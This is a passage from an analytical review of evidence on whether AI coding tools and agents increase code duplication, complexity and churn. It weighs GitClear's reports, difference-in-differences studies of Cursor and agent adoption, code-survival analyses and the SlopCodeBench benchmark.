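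Harding's January 2026 study avoids this problem by using records of AI use from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. All the developers worked on commercial teams. Harding sorted their weeks by how much they used AI and compared output on measures including commit count and GitClear's estimate of durable code change. Regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users.

Harding did not credit AI with most of that gap. Senior engineers, who were already productive, tend to adopt new tools early. So do startups, where the median developer produces 89% more durable code than at a large company. People also use AI more when they are absorbed in building something. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect* adds that nobody measured the developers' experience directly. Harding inferred it partly from their commit rate, since regular AI users made 22.5 commits a week and a typical contributor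 makes about eight.

Harding compared each developer's weekly output with the same week a year earlier, so that developers who were already fast in 2024 would not inflate the apparent effect of AI. Regular AI users produced about 25% more than they had the year before, a small fraction of the original gap.

Even the 25% isn't purely an effect of AI. The developers had another year of experience, which would raise the figure, but some already used AI in 2024, which would lower it. Harding's choice of weeks could also matter. If people use AI most in their busiest weeks, he was comparing busy weeks in 2025 with ordinary weeks in 2024.

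The year-earlier comparison covered output, but for copying and churn Harding compared AI users with non-users, so differences in seniority and workplace could explain much of what he found. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, compared with nine for non-users, and the gap in churn was 2.2 times the gap in output. Copied lines were almost exactly proportional to output, so on this measure regular users produced no more duplication for the amount of work they did.

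That result seems at odds with GitClear's earlier warnings. Harding attributes it to experienced developers, who know how much trouble duplicated code causes and remove it before it reaches the product. He predicted that by the end of 2026 duplication would be highest among moderate users, as less experienced developers took up the tools.

He had also become less sure what churn means. In 2024, he and Kloster described it as a sign that code was incomplete or wrong when the developer submitted it. By 2026, he discussed churn under the heading of refactoring and wrote that it was far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code".

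GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells software that tracks these measures, and Harding and Kloster recommended such tools to managers. GitClear (2025) also published a list of ways to frame its second report, including "The year that copy/paste won". But the January 2026 study doesn't fit a simple sales pitch based on alarm, because it attributes most of the gap to the users and finds no disproportionate copying. I think the shifting definitions are a bigger problem than the sales motive, and outsiders can't easily recalculate the trends because much of the code is private.

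### Copies that text matching misses

Academic researchers have measured duplication in AI-written code without relying on GitClear. Their results conflict, partly because they looked for different kinds of copy.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for functions that do the same job but are written differently. They used a model to convert each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for functions with similar purposes. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every function already in the repository and recorded the closest match. They excluded functions that a developer had only moved or renamed. The average similarity score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

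Agents therefore seem to rewrite existing logic more often than people do, but the evidence comes from 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI. The scoring method may also exaggerate the gap because it keeps only each pull request's closest match. A pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances to score highly, and agents may have added more functions.

In a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests, Huang and colleagues found only small differences in cyclomatic complexity. Reviewers' comments on agents' work were, if anything, more neutral or positive in tone. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code hides redundancy from reviewers. That may be right, but they measured the tone of the comments, which doesn't show whether reviewers noticed duplicated code.

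Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for code with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and matched it with code of similar size written in the same repository before AI first appeared there. A text-matching tool flagged 27.6% of the human-written lines as duplicates, but only 14.3% of the AI-written ones. Nearly all the difference came from copies in separate files.

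One explanation is that people copy and paste, while a language model writes a new version each time. The tool Mao and colleagues used would catch pasted copies but miss many of the new versions. *Are Classical Clone Detectors Good Enough For the AI Era?* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about older detectors, whose makers tested them mainly on human-written code. But this can't be the full explanation, because GitClear also matches text and found that copying increased.

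Mao and colleagues worried that their human set, which was up to twice as large as the AI set, gave its files more chances to match one another. The result held when they used one human example for each AI example. But their concern suggests that the tool searched for copies within each set. If so, it could have missed an AI-written function that repeated a human-written one elsewhere in the repository, which is the kind of copy Harding complains about. The sample also consists of code that somebody chose to label, most of it from general-purpose chatbots, so it reveals little about coding agents.

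Kornilov's *AI Development Study Finds No Clear Link to Code Duplication* describes a smaller study, which found no clear trend in duplication across 14 well-maintained open-source projects from 2021 to 2026. The study used Slopo, a tool that compares embeddings to find similar code in distant parts of a codebase. Kornilov cautions that 14 projects are too few and too varied to rule out a trend. The selection also left out projects built solely with AI and favoured teams that look after their code, who are the most likely to remove copies.

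Slopo's settings could also matter. As rafal-qa explains in *Slopo*, the version from around the time of the study excluded exact duplicates by default. With that setting, the tool ignores the copies that GitClear counts. Matching by meaning also produces false alarms, and Slopo's documentation says that much of the similar code it reports may not be duplication. The study is therefore weak evidence against GitClear's trend, though it suggests that a steep rise in rewritten logic isn't obvious in every well-kept project.

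Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, avoided having to identify AI code by giving the work to agents. Their benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of about five tasks, each set in a real open-source repository. Within a chain, the agent's code carries over from one task to the next. Each task has a reference solution that calls particular existing functions, so the researchers could check whether the agent called them too. They counted a function as duplicated if the agent did not call it but did call at least 80% of the other functions that function relied on.

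The share of chains containing such a duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the fifth, while the agents' test pass rate barely changed. The agents often knew about the code they failed to reuse, so better search would not fix the problem. In every configuration, they opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written earlier but called only 67% to 86% of them.

The share of chains with duplication could rise to 50.8% without the agents becoming more careless. Ma and colleagues count a chain as duplicated from its first duplicate onwards, so the share can't fall. If each task independently had the same 13.8% chance of producing a duplicate, about 52% of chains would contain one after five tasks. The benchmark has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

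### How long AI-written code lasts

Independent evidence on churn is also mixed. Faros found a steep rise across its customers, but had no comparison group. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and measured the share that developers later reverted, or undid. Developers reverted 11.5% of the human-written requests, 14.5% of those by the agent Devin and 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Reverts are only one part of churn, and the study covers old versions of the agents, but the differences between agents make a single figure for "AI code" hard to interpret.

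Mao and colleagues tracked later edits of every kind. In the first week after a commit, AI-assisted and human-written code differed little. Over 30 and 90 days, developers returned to the AI-assisted code more often, changed more of it and took longer to stop changing it. A minority of commits accounted for most of the extra work. GitClear's two-week window would miss much of this later rework, so churn could level off without AI-written code becoming more durable.

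## Whether AI tools cause the decline

GitClear's records show developers copying more code and moving less of it as AI tools spread, but layoffs and changes in the sample could also have contributed. To find out whether the tools are responsible, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the same codebases without them. The most careful studies compare open-source projects that adopted AI tools with similar projects that didn't. Most of their estimates put total complexity 26% to 43% higher after adoption, and none shows a clear change in duplication. Other researchers have followed individual AI-written changes to see what problems they introduce and how soon somebody rewrites them.

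### Comparing changes instead of levels

Comparing AI users with non-users is misleading if the users were different to begin with, as Harding found. Comparing a project with its own past avoids that problem, but anything else that changed in the meantime also affects the result. Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, combines the two comparisons.

Suppose the online shop adopts an AI code editor in January, and the total complexity score of its code rises 50% by June, from 1,000 to 1,500. A rival shop doesn't adopt one, and its score rises 20%, from 2,000 to 2,400. If the adopter's score would also have risen 20% without the editor, it would have reached 1,200. Its actual score is 25% higher than that, so the editor's estimated effect is a 25% increase in complexity. The rival's higher starting score doesn't affect the estimate, because the comparison uses percentage growth.

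The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups' code would have followed similar trends without the editor, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe how the shop's code would have changed without the editor, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. Even if they did, something else may have changed when the shop adopted the editor. For example, a team might adopt an AI editor because it is about to start an ambitious new product, and the estimate would then count the product's complexity as an effect of the editor.

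### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

He and colleagues identified adopters by a configuration file containing instructions for Cursor, and used the date the file first appeared as the adoption date. They found 806 adopters with at least ten stars, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They used each GitHub project's recent activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor, then matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language, giving 1,380 comparison projects.

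Most adopters were small projects, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars. The matching was imperfect, since adopters averaged about 1,060 stars just before adoption and the comparison projects about 330. Difference-in-differences allows for such gaps if the two groups were following similar trends, and the main analysis found no significant difference in their trends before adoption.

He and colleagues measured the code each month with SonarQube, an analysis tool. Its complexity score resembles cyclomatic complexity but adds points for nesting, such as an "if" inside a loop. They used the total for the whole codebase, which rises as a project adds code, even if each new function is as simple as the old ones. They measured duplication as the percentage of lines that are duplicated, so growth alone doesn't raise it.

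They ran the comparison with three statistical methods. In the table, "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Change after adopting Cursor | Main method | Older regression method | Cohort-by-cohort method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (n.s.) | +17.8% | −0.7% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (n.s.) |
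| Total complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (n.s.) |
| Share of lines duplicated | +7.0% (n.s.) | +1.6% (n.s.) | −0.3% (n.s.) |

The average gain in lines added came from a short burst. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was gone after the second month. Warnings and complexity stayed high for the six months that He and colleagues followed.

Most of the extra warnings were probably minor. In a sample of 195,010 warnings from projects that adopted Cursor, breaches of naming conventions rose from about 12 to 33 per project per month. New security warnings roughly doubled, but only from 1.8 to 3.8, and warnings about outdated functions fell. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show whether Cursor caused the changes.

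A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much anyone used it. He and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on projects where the people who edited the file also made at least 80% of the commits. Warnings and complexity rose more in those projects, as one would expect if Cursor was responsible. The comparison projects weren't free of AI, because their developers could use ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot without leaving a trace. The estimates therefore measure the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used, which may be smaller than the effect of AI as a whole.

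The biggest reason for doubt is in the last column of the table. The cohort-by-cohort method, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results, shows no significant rise in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues suggest that many of the monthly groups were too small to reveal an effect. But small groups can't be the whole explanation, because the method's standard error implies a 95% range for complexity of about −23% to +20%, which doesn't overlap with the main method's range of about 27% to 57%.

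The main method also adjusts for changes in a project after adoption, such as new contributors, whereas the cohort method uses only information from before adoption. It isn't clear which approach is better here. The cohort result is hard to explain, since the same method found 54% more lines added, and so much new code would normally raise total complexity. He et al. ask readers to treat the quality findings with caution, a warning that many people who quote the 41.6% figure leave out.

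### How much of the rise comes from growth

To test whether volume alone explains the rise, He and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each month's complexity from the previous month's complexity, codebase size, lines added and whether the project had adopted Cursor.

Codebase size had the largest effect on complexity and warnings. If the variables are logarithms, as in the main analysis, a codebase that grows by 10% gains about 8% in both. After the model allowed for size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9% compared with similar projects without Cursor.

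This supports the volume explanation for warnings and for most of the rise in complexity. The remaining 9% is the best evidence in the study that Cursor's code was more convoluted than developers would otherwise have written. The exact split is uncertain because He and colleagues also list lines of code among the controls in their main analysis, so growth may not account for the whole gap between 41.6% and 9%. The 9% is also an immediate effect, which would build up somewhat if complexity carries over from one month to the next.

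They used similar models to test whether complexity and warnings slow later work. According to the paper, doubling complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, and doubling warnings cuts them by 50.3%. These percentages don't match the paper's coefficients, which are −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings. With logged variables, doubling complexity multiplies later lines added by 2 to the power of −0.718, or about 0.61, which is a cut of about 39%. Doubling warnings gives a cut of about 33%.

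Other figures in the paper suggest that the variables are indeed logged. In the complexity model, Cursor's coefficient is 1.044, which means 2.84 times as many lines added. Complexity would have to reach about 4.3 times its original level, an increase of a little over 300%, to cancel that gain. This fits the paper's break-even point of roughly a "3x increase". The break-even point for warnings, a fivefold increase, fits too.

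The correction makes the estimated slowdown from technical debt much smaller. A 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce later lines added by about 22%, compared with about 41% using the paper's printed percentage. A team that adds fewer lines also isn't necessarily working more slowly, since it might be consolidating its code. Experiments that give people or agents the same task in tidy and untidy code test the effect of untidy code more directly.

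### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

In early versions of Cursor, a developer supervised most edits. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to coding agents that open their own pull requests. They included only projects with at least ten agent-written pull requests and dated adoption from the first one. They separated projects with no sign of an AI code editor from those that had used one before adopting the agent.

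| Change after adopting an agent | No AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% (n.s.) |
| Static analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (n.s.) |
| Total complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of lines duplicated | +7.9% (n.s.) | −0.9% (n.s.) |
| Share of lines that are comments | +4.3% (n.s.) | +22.3% |

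In projects that had not already used an AI editor, agents greatly increased output as well as complexity, so the growth in code may explain much of the rise in complexity. Projects that had already used an AI editor added no more code than before, yet their complexity still rose by 43%. Taken at face value, this suggests that agents write more convoluted code.

But complexity in those projects was already significantly higher than in the comparison group two months before the agent arrived. The projects had been using AI editors, which raise complexity by themselves, according to He and colleagues. The increase attributed to the agents may therefore have begun before they arrived. This group also had only 73 comparison projects for its 117 adopters. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge scattered differences before adoption and call them "concerning", but not widespread enough to show clearly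 that the groups were on different trends.

Good matches were also hard to find. The model that estimated each project's likelihood of adoption ranked a random adopter above a random non-adopter at least 92% of the time, which means that few non-adopters closely resembled the adopters.

The two studies share a research group, a method and a measuring tool, so they are not fully independent. Together they make it likely that projects become more complex after adopting AI tools. They are much less conclusive about how much of that added complexity the projects would have gained if they had grown as fast without AI.

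### Why duplication can rise and still look flat

Neither study found a significant change in duplication, while GitClear reported an 81% rise between 2023 and 2026. GitClear measured something different from the two studies, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

GitClear measures the code developers are changing now, whereas SonarQube measures the entire codebase, including code from years ago. Suppose 5% of the lines in the shop's existing code are duplicated, and the rate in its new code is 81% higher, or about 9%. When new code makes up a tenth of the codebase, the overall share will be 5.4%, only 8% higher than before. Both studies' estimates for projects new to these tools were similar, at 7.0% and 7.9%, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. For Cursor, the 95% range runs from about −2% to +17%.

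The null results therefore rule out a very large jump in the duplicated share of these codebases, but not a large increase in copying in new code. Even if the share stays constant, the amount of duplicated code grows with the codebase. If the shop's code grows by 30% and 5% of it is still duplicated, developers have 30% more duplicated lines to keep consistent.

The comparisons also differ, because He and colleagues use difference-in-differences, which removes any trend that adopters and non-adopters share. If developers everywhere copied more code, whether because they were using ChatGPT or for a reason unrelated to AI, the increase would appear in GitClear's figures but not in those of He and colleagues.

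SonarQube also counts only longer copies, usually at least ten consecutive duplicate statements or 100 duplicate tokens (the words and symbols that make up code), while GitClear's block measure starts at five lines. If an agent repeats a short rounding function in six files, GitClear may count it and SonarQube will usually miss it. Neither tool is designed to find an agent's rewritten version of an existing function, the kind of duplication Huang and colleagues looked for.

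GitClear's data include many commercial teams and extend into 2026, whereas the Cursor data cover open-source projects up to August 2025. He et al. did see signs of a modest rise in duplication among the heaviest Cursor users. On this evidence, the rise in duplication that GitClear reports could be real and AI could be part of the reason, but nobody has shown that adopting an AI tool makes a codebase more repetitive than it would otherwise have become.

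### Tracing problems to individual commits

Researchers can look at what each AI-written change adds and removes instead of comparing whole projects. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 commits in 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit sign of one of five AI tools, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. The researchers ran static analysis on the code just before and just after each commit, and attributed a new problem to the commit if the problem was on a line the commit had changed.

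They found 484,366 problems, but 91% of the AI commits introduced none. The rest averaged more than 17 each. About 89% of the problems were code smells, which are signs of poor maintainability that don't necessarily break anything. The most common, found more than 41,000 times, was catching every kind of error with a single handler, the habit Harding complains about. In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote a block that ignored any failure to load a file.

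AI commits introduced 432,748 code smells but also fixed 439,817, a net reduction of 7,069, or under 2% of the number introduced. The method slightly favours this result, because it counted a smell as fixed wherever it disappeared but as introduced only on a changed line. It is safer to conclude that the additions and removals roughly cancelled out. But AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

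Liu and colleagues then checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of the code. Of the 464,900 they could trace, 105,364 (22.7%) remained. Problems more than nine months old were about as likely to remain as those less than three months old. This suggests that developers tend to fix a problem soon or leave it alone, although the older commits may have come from different tools and projects. Some problems disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file.

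Liu and colleagues found that AI-written changes leave many problems behind, but their study can't show whether AI raised the rate of problems. They chose not to compare these changes with human-written commits because developers often use AI without recording it, which would make a supposedly human group unreliable. Their detection method was also imperfect. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real, and the method had correctly judged whether a problem survived in about 85% of cases.

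Static analysis also misses many problems that developers recognise. For *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for the problem they were fixing, read conversations in which ChatGPT apologised for a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. They compiled a list of 87 types of problem from 230 confirmed commits, 453 exchanges and 185 interview passages.

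Mistakes in what the code does were the largest category, at 38.8% of cases, and errors that stop a program from building made up about a quarter. But the cases also include duplicated or unneeded code, overengineered solutions, failure to use an available function and drift from the original architecture. So developers are noticing damage to the codebase as a whole, as well as bugs.

The list can't show how common each problem is, because it contains only mistakes that somebody noticed and blamed on AI. A developer may write "fix bug introduced by Copilot" after finding a wrong value, but a gradual loss of structure seldom comes from a single commit. The results also depend on where researchers look. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally unsuitable algorithm in the conversations and only seven in the commits, probably because developers rejected most of that code before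 it reached the codebase.

### Whether developers rewrite AI code sooner

If AI-written code were as disposable as critics fear, developers should have to change it sooner than human-written code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. It compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project, giving each pull request equal weight.

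Developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines by the end, compared with 34.5% of the human lines. At any given moment, an agent's line that was still intact was 17% less likely to be changed than a human one (hazard ratio 0.83). Within 14 days, the window GitClear uses for churn, developers changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of lines by the autonomous agent Devin and 8.3% of lines by more closely supervised tools, mainly Copilot and Codex.

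The advantage for agents depends on how the data are analyzed. If every line counts equally, a few huge pull requests, including a human one with more than 34,000 lines, dominate the result, and the difference is no longer significant. The advantage also nearly disappears for the supervised tools when the comparison is limited to pull requests merged in the same project and month, although few months had enough of both kinds for a precise estimate. But none of the analyses showed agents' code as a whole changing significantly sooner.

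Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Mao and colleagues found that developers reworked AI-assisted code more over 30 and 90 days. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that developers replaced agent-written lines about as fast as human-written ones overall, but with a hazard ratio of 1.49 for bug-fixing changes.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed one set of code in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to find out why such studies disagree. For the supervised tools, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed developers changing Devin's code sooner. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines in a project, so those lines are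 closer to a single piece of evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

Results can be just as sensitive to how researchers classify the reason for a change, which they often do by searching commit messages for keywords. In *Will It Survive?*, a search that allowed partial words matched the security term "auth" inside "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of testing and security changes to agents' code from 3.9% to 29.7%. The later reanalysis also found that Xia and Miller's result on bug fixes depended on how each change was classified.

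The evidence therefore goes against the idea that agents' code is generally disposable. But code can last because it works well or because nobody maintains it. If Harding is right that teams are neglecting old code, long survival could be a symptom of that neglect. Rahman and colleagues checked for one sign of hidden problems, a higher share of bug fixes among later changes. The difference was small, with bug fixes making up 35.6% of later changes to agents' code and 32.5% of those to human code. This comparison can't detect a redundant function that works and that nobody changes again.

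### Less stable releases

DORA's surveys measure the stability of new releases. In the 2024 results, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?* (Mackay, 2026), an article written for a software-testing company. By 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher output. Its association with stability was still negative, as Google Cloud (2025) reported and Harvey (2025) confirmed in *DORA 2025*.

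Google Cloud attributes the instability to more changes passing through weak controls, such as poor automated tests. Harvey told TechTarget it was "no surprise" that output recovered first, since teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". If he is right, stability should improve as teams adapt.

These are associations in survey answers, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may also be more willing to release risky changes. Comparing AI users with non-users is also getting harder, because 95% of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey relied on AI. And a failed release is weak evidence of the state of the codebase. Well-structured code can fail because a team ships too many changes at once, and a badly tangled system can run for years without an incident if nobody changes it much.

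DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment from AI describes a J-shaped curve, according to DevOps Paradox, in which productivity dips for the first one to three months before output climbs. He et al. found almost the reverse in open-source projects, where output surged at once but the gain disappeared after two months. The difference may arise because companies need time to train people and change their processes, while volunteers can try a new tool enthusiastically and drop it as soon as it frustrates them.

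## How code changes when agents extend their own work

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents degrade their own code by having 15 AI models extend code they had written repeatedly and measuring it after every step. Complexity became more concentrated in a few functions in 77% of runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code rose in 75.5%.

### A specification that keeps growing

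SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. Its makers wrote the problems by hand. Gabriel Orlanski, who leads the project, says in Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) that the histories of real projects were unsuitable because too much unrelated work happens between one feature and the next.

In the problem code_search, for example, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third requires the tool to match the structure of code as well as its text, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The agent doesn't see later specifications. If it scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version, it will have a lot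 to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints, which it could avoid by keeping the code for each language separate.

The specifications describe only what the program must accept and produce, so the agent chooses the internal design. It must then build on its own code, because nobody repairs or replaces that code between checkpoints. It starts each checkpoint in a new session with its old code but no record of the earlier conversation. The tests are hidden, and the agent never learns whether it passed. The standard prompt tells it to solve the specification completely and adds, "That is all you need to do."

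### How the benchmark measures decline

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already highly complex. To calculate it, Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root means that a long but simple function doesn't count for too much. They then add up the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 and divide by the total:

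erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the online shop's pricing code has three functions. The largest has 64 lines and a complexity of 12, the second has 25 lines and a complexity of 4, and the third has 16 lines and a complexity of 3. Only the largest is above the cutoff. A developer adding a new discount can either put it in that function, which increases it to 81 lines and a complexity of 15, or write a new function with 16 lines and a complexity of 3.

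| | Mass of the largest function | Mass of the others | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 12 × √64 = 96 | 20 + 12 | 96/128 = 0.75 |
| Discount added to the largest function | 15 × √81 = 135 | 20 + 12 | 135/167 = 0.81 |
| Discount in a new function | 96 | 20 + 12 + 12 | 96/140 = 0.69 |

Both changes could pass the same tests. Their erosion scores differ, but erosion can also change sharply for trivial reasons, especially in small programs. If the largest function had a complexity of 10 instead of 12, erosion would be zero. Adding one "if" would then push the function past the cutoff and raise erosion to about 0.73. Splitting the original function into two, with complexities of 7 and 6, would lower erosion from 0.75 to zero, whether or not the code became easier to read.

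Orlanski and colleagues chose a cutoff of 10 because Radon, a popular code analysis tool, uses it. They also tried cutoffs of 8 and 12 and other ways of counting size. Under every version, erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint. They don't report whether the difference between agents' code and people's code is as large under the other cutoffs.

The second measure, verbosity, covers wasteful lines:

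verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or belong to a clone ÷ all lines of code

The researchers wrote 137 rules against wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once or a loop that rebuilds a list when a filter would do. A line that breaks a rule counts only once, even if it breaks other rules or is also duplicated.

Code duplication and function complexity were measured separately because either can increase without the other. A team could instead ask an AI model to rate the code, although fixed formulas at least give the same answer every time. In *If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026), an engineer at the software company Earendil says that asking a model is probably the industry's most common method, but that in his experience it rarely works.

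### Patch after patch

As the programs grew, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. A bigger program naturally has a greater number of complex functions, but the rise in erosion means that they also took up a larger share of the whole.

For example, the agent using Claude Opus 4.7 made the main function more complex at every checkpoint of the problem forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. This function reads the user's command and passes it to the right part of the program. Its complexity rose from 13 to 92 and its length from 38 to 240 lines, so its mass grew almost 18-fold. The first version used Python's standard library to read the options a user types. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced that with a hand-written loop that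 had two near-identical branches for each of seven options, one for the option followed by a space and one for the option followed by an equals sign. The agent never wrote a shared helper function for the seven pairs.

In code_search, one solution ended with nearly all of its decisions in a single 117-line function. Orlanski, in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, describes a worse one from an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. GPT-5.2-Codex had written a search function of more than 140 lines that assembled the same kind of result record in four places, so changing the output format would require the same edit four times. Orlanski would have used a loop of a few lines, with separate matching code for each type of rule, so that a developer could add a new type without changing the loop.

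Agents also copied whole functions. At the third checkpoint of circuit_eval, a problem about simulating digital circuits, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function for reading numbers. The fourth checkpoint required the program to handle an "unknown" value as well as 0 and 1. The agent wrote a second, 75-line function that was mostly a copy of the first, instead of adding an option to the existing one. It then added more than 4,500 lines by the eighth checkpoint without merging the two. It did the same with the much larger code that evaluates circuits.

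This kind of copying explains most of the rise in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96% over the course of the problems, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The agents' style stayed about as wordy as at the start, but they repeated more of their own code. Ma and colleagues also found duplicates building up from task to task in codebases that people had started.

Orlanski told Snorkel AI that models "refuse to ever delete code unless there's no other choice". In one problem he described, the agent writes a calculation at the first checkpoint and the specification tells it to reuse that calculation at the fifth, but models often rewrote it from scratch and got it wrong. Fresh sessions may contribute to this, because the agent has to rediscover its own work in each one.

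### Compared with human projects

To see whether software normally changes this way, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose in | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
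| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Erosion usually rose in agents' code, but in only about half of the human projects. Verbosity rose in most human projects too, though by less than in agents' code.

The averages are weaker evidence of decay than they seem because, by a rough estimate, most of the gap between agents and people was already there in the agents' first versions, which were tangled and wordy before the agents extended them. If agents' erosion rose steadily by 0.0264 per checkpoint, an average of 0.68 implies that their first versions scored about 0.62. A similar calculation puts their initial verbosity at about 0.41.

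Part of the gap in verbosity also comes from how the researchers chose the rules. They drew partly on wasteful agent-written code and on social media complaints about it, so the rules are better at catching wasteful code from agents than from people. This bias matters less for the trend, which came almost entirely from duplication.

The per-step figures are the weakest part of the comparison. For an agent, a step is a complete new feature in a small program. The number of lines it changed in a step averaged 97% of the size of the codebase early in a problem and about 30% late in one. For a human project, a step is the gap between two randomly sampled commits, which might contain one small fix or a year of work. In a large codebase, old code also dilutes whatever developers add. Agents' erosion rose five times as fast per step, but that doesn't mean they do five times as much damage for the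 same amount of work.

Popular, well-kept projects do not seem to have set an unfairly high standard. Projects with fewer than 100 stars had an average erosion of 0.33, slightly below the 0.37 of those with at least 10,000, and their verbosity was 0.21, against 0.19. However, all of the projects had been maintained, and the researchers did not have human developers work through the same 36 problems. A human comparison group would show how much of the decline comes from the agents and how much from specifications that keep changing.

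The human projects also provide a little evidence about AI's effect on real codebases. Among the 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, 59% had higher erosion afterwards and 55% had higher verbosity. The typical rise in erosion was 0.014, about half the rise in an agent's program over a single checkpoint. AI tools could have caused some of these increases, but so could two more years of ordinary growth.

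### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts meant to make agents write better code, testing them on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt forbids huge functions that do everything and tells the agent to avoid heavy nesting, long chains of "if" and "else", and unnecessary error checks. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check that it is correct and then refactor.

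| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
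| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion was 0.21, below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity was close to the human level. Agents can therefore write code that scores as well as people's code on these two measures, at least in small programs. However, the prompt lists several of the faults that the measures count, so some of the improvement may not extend to other aspects of code quality.

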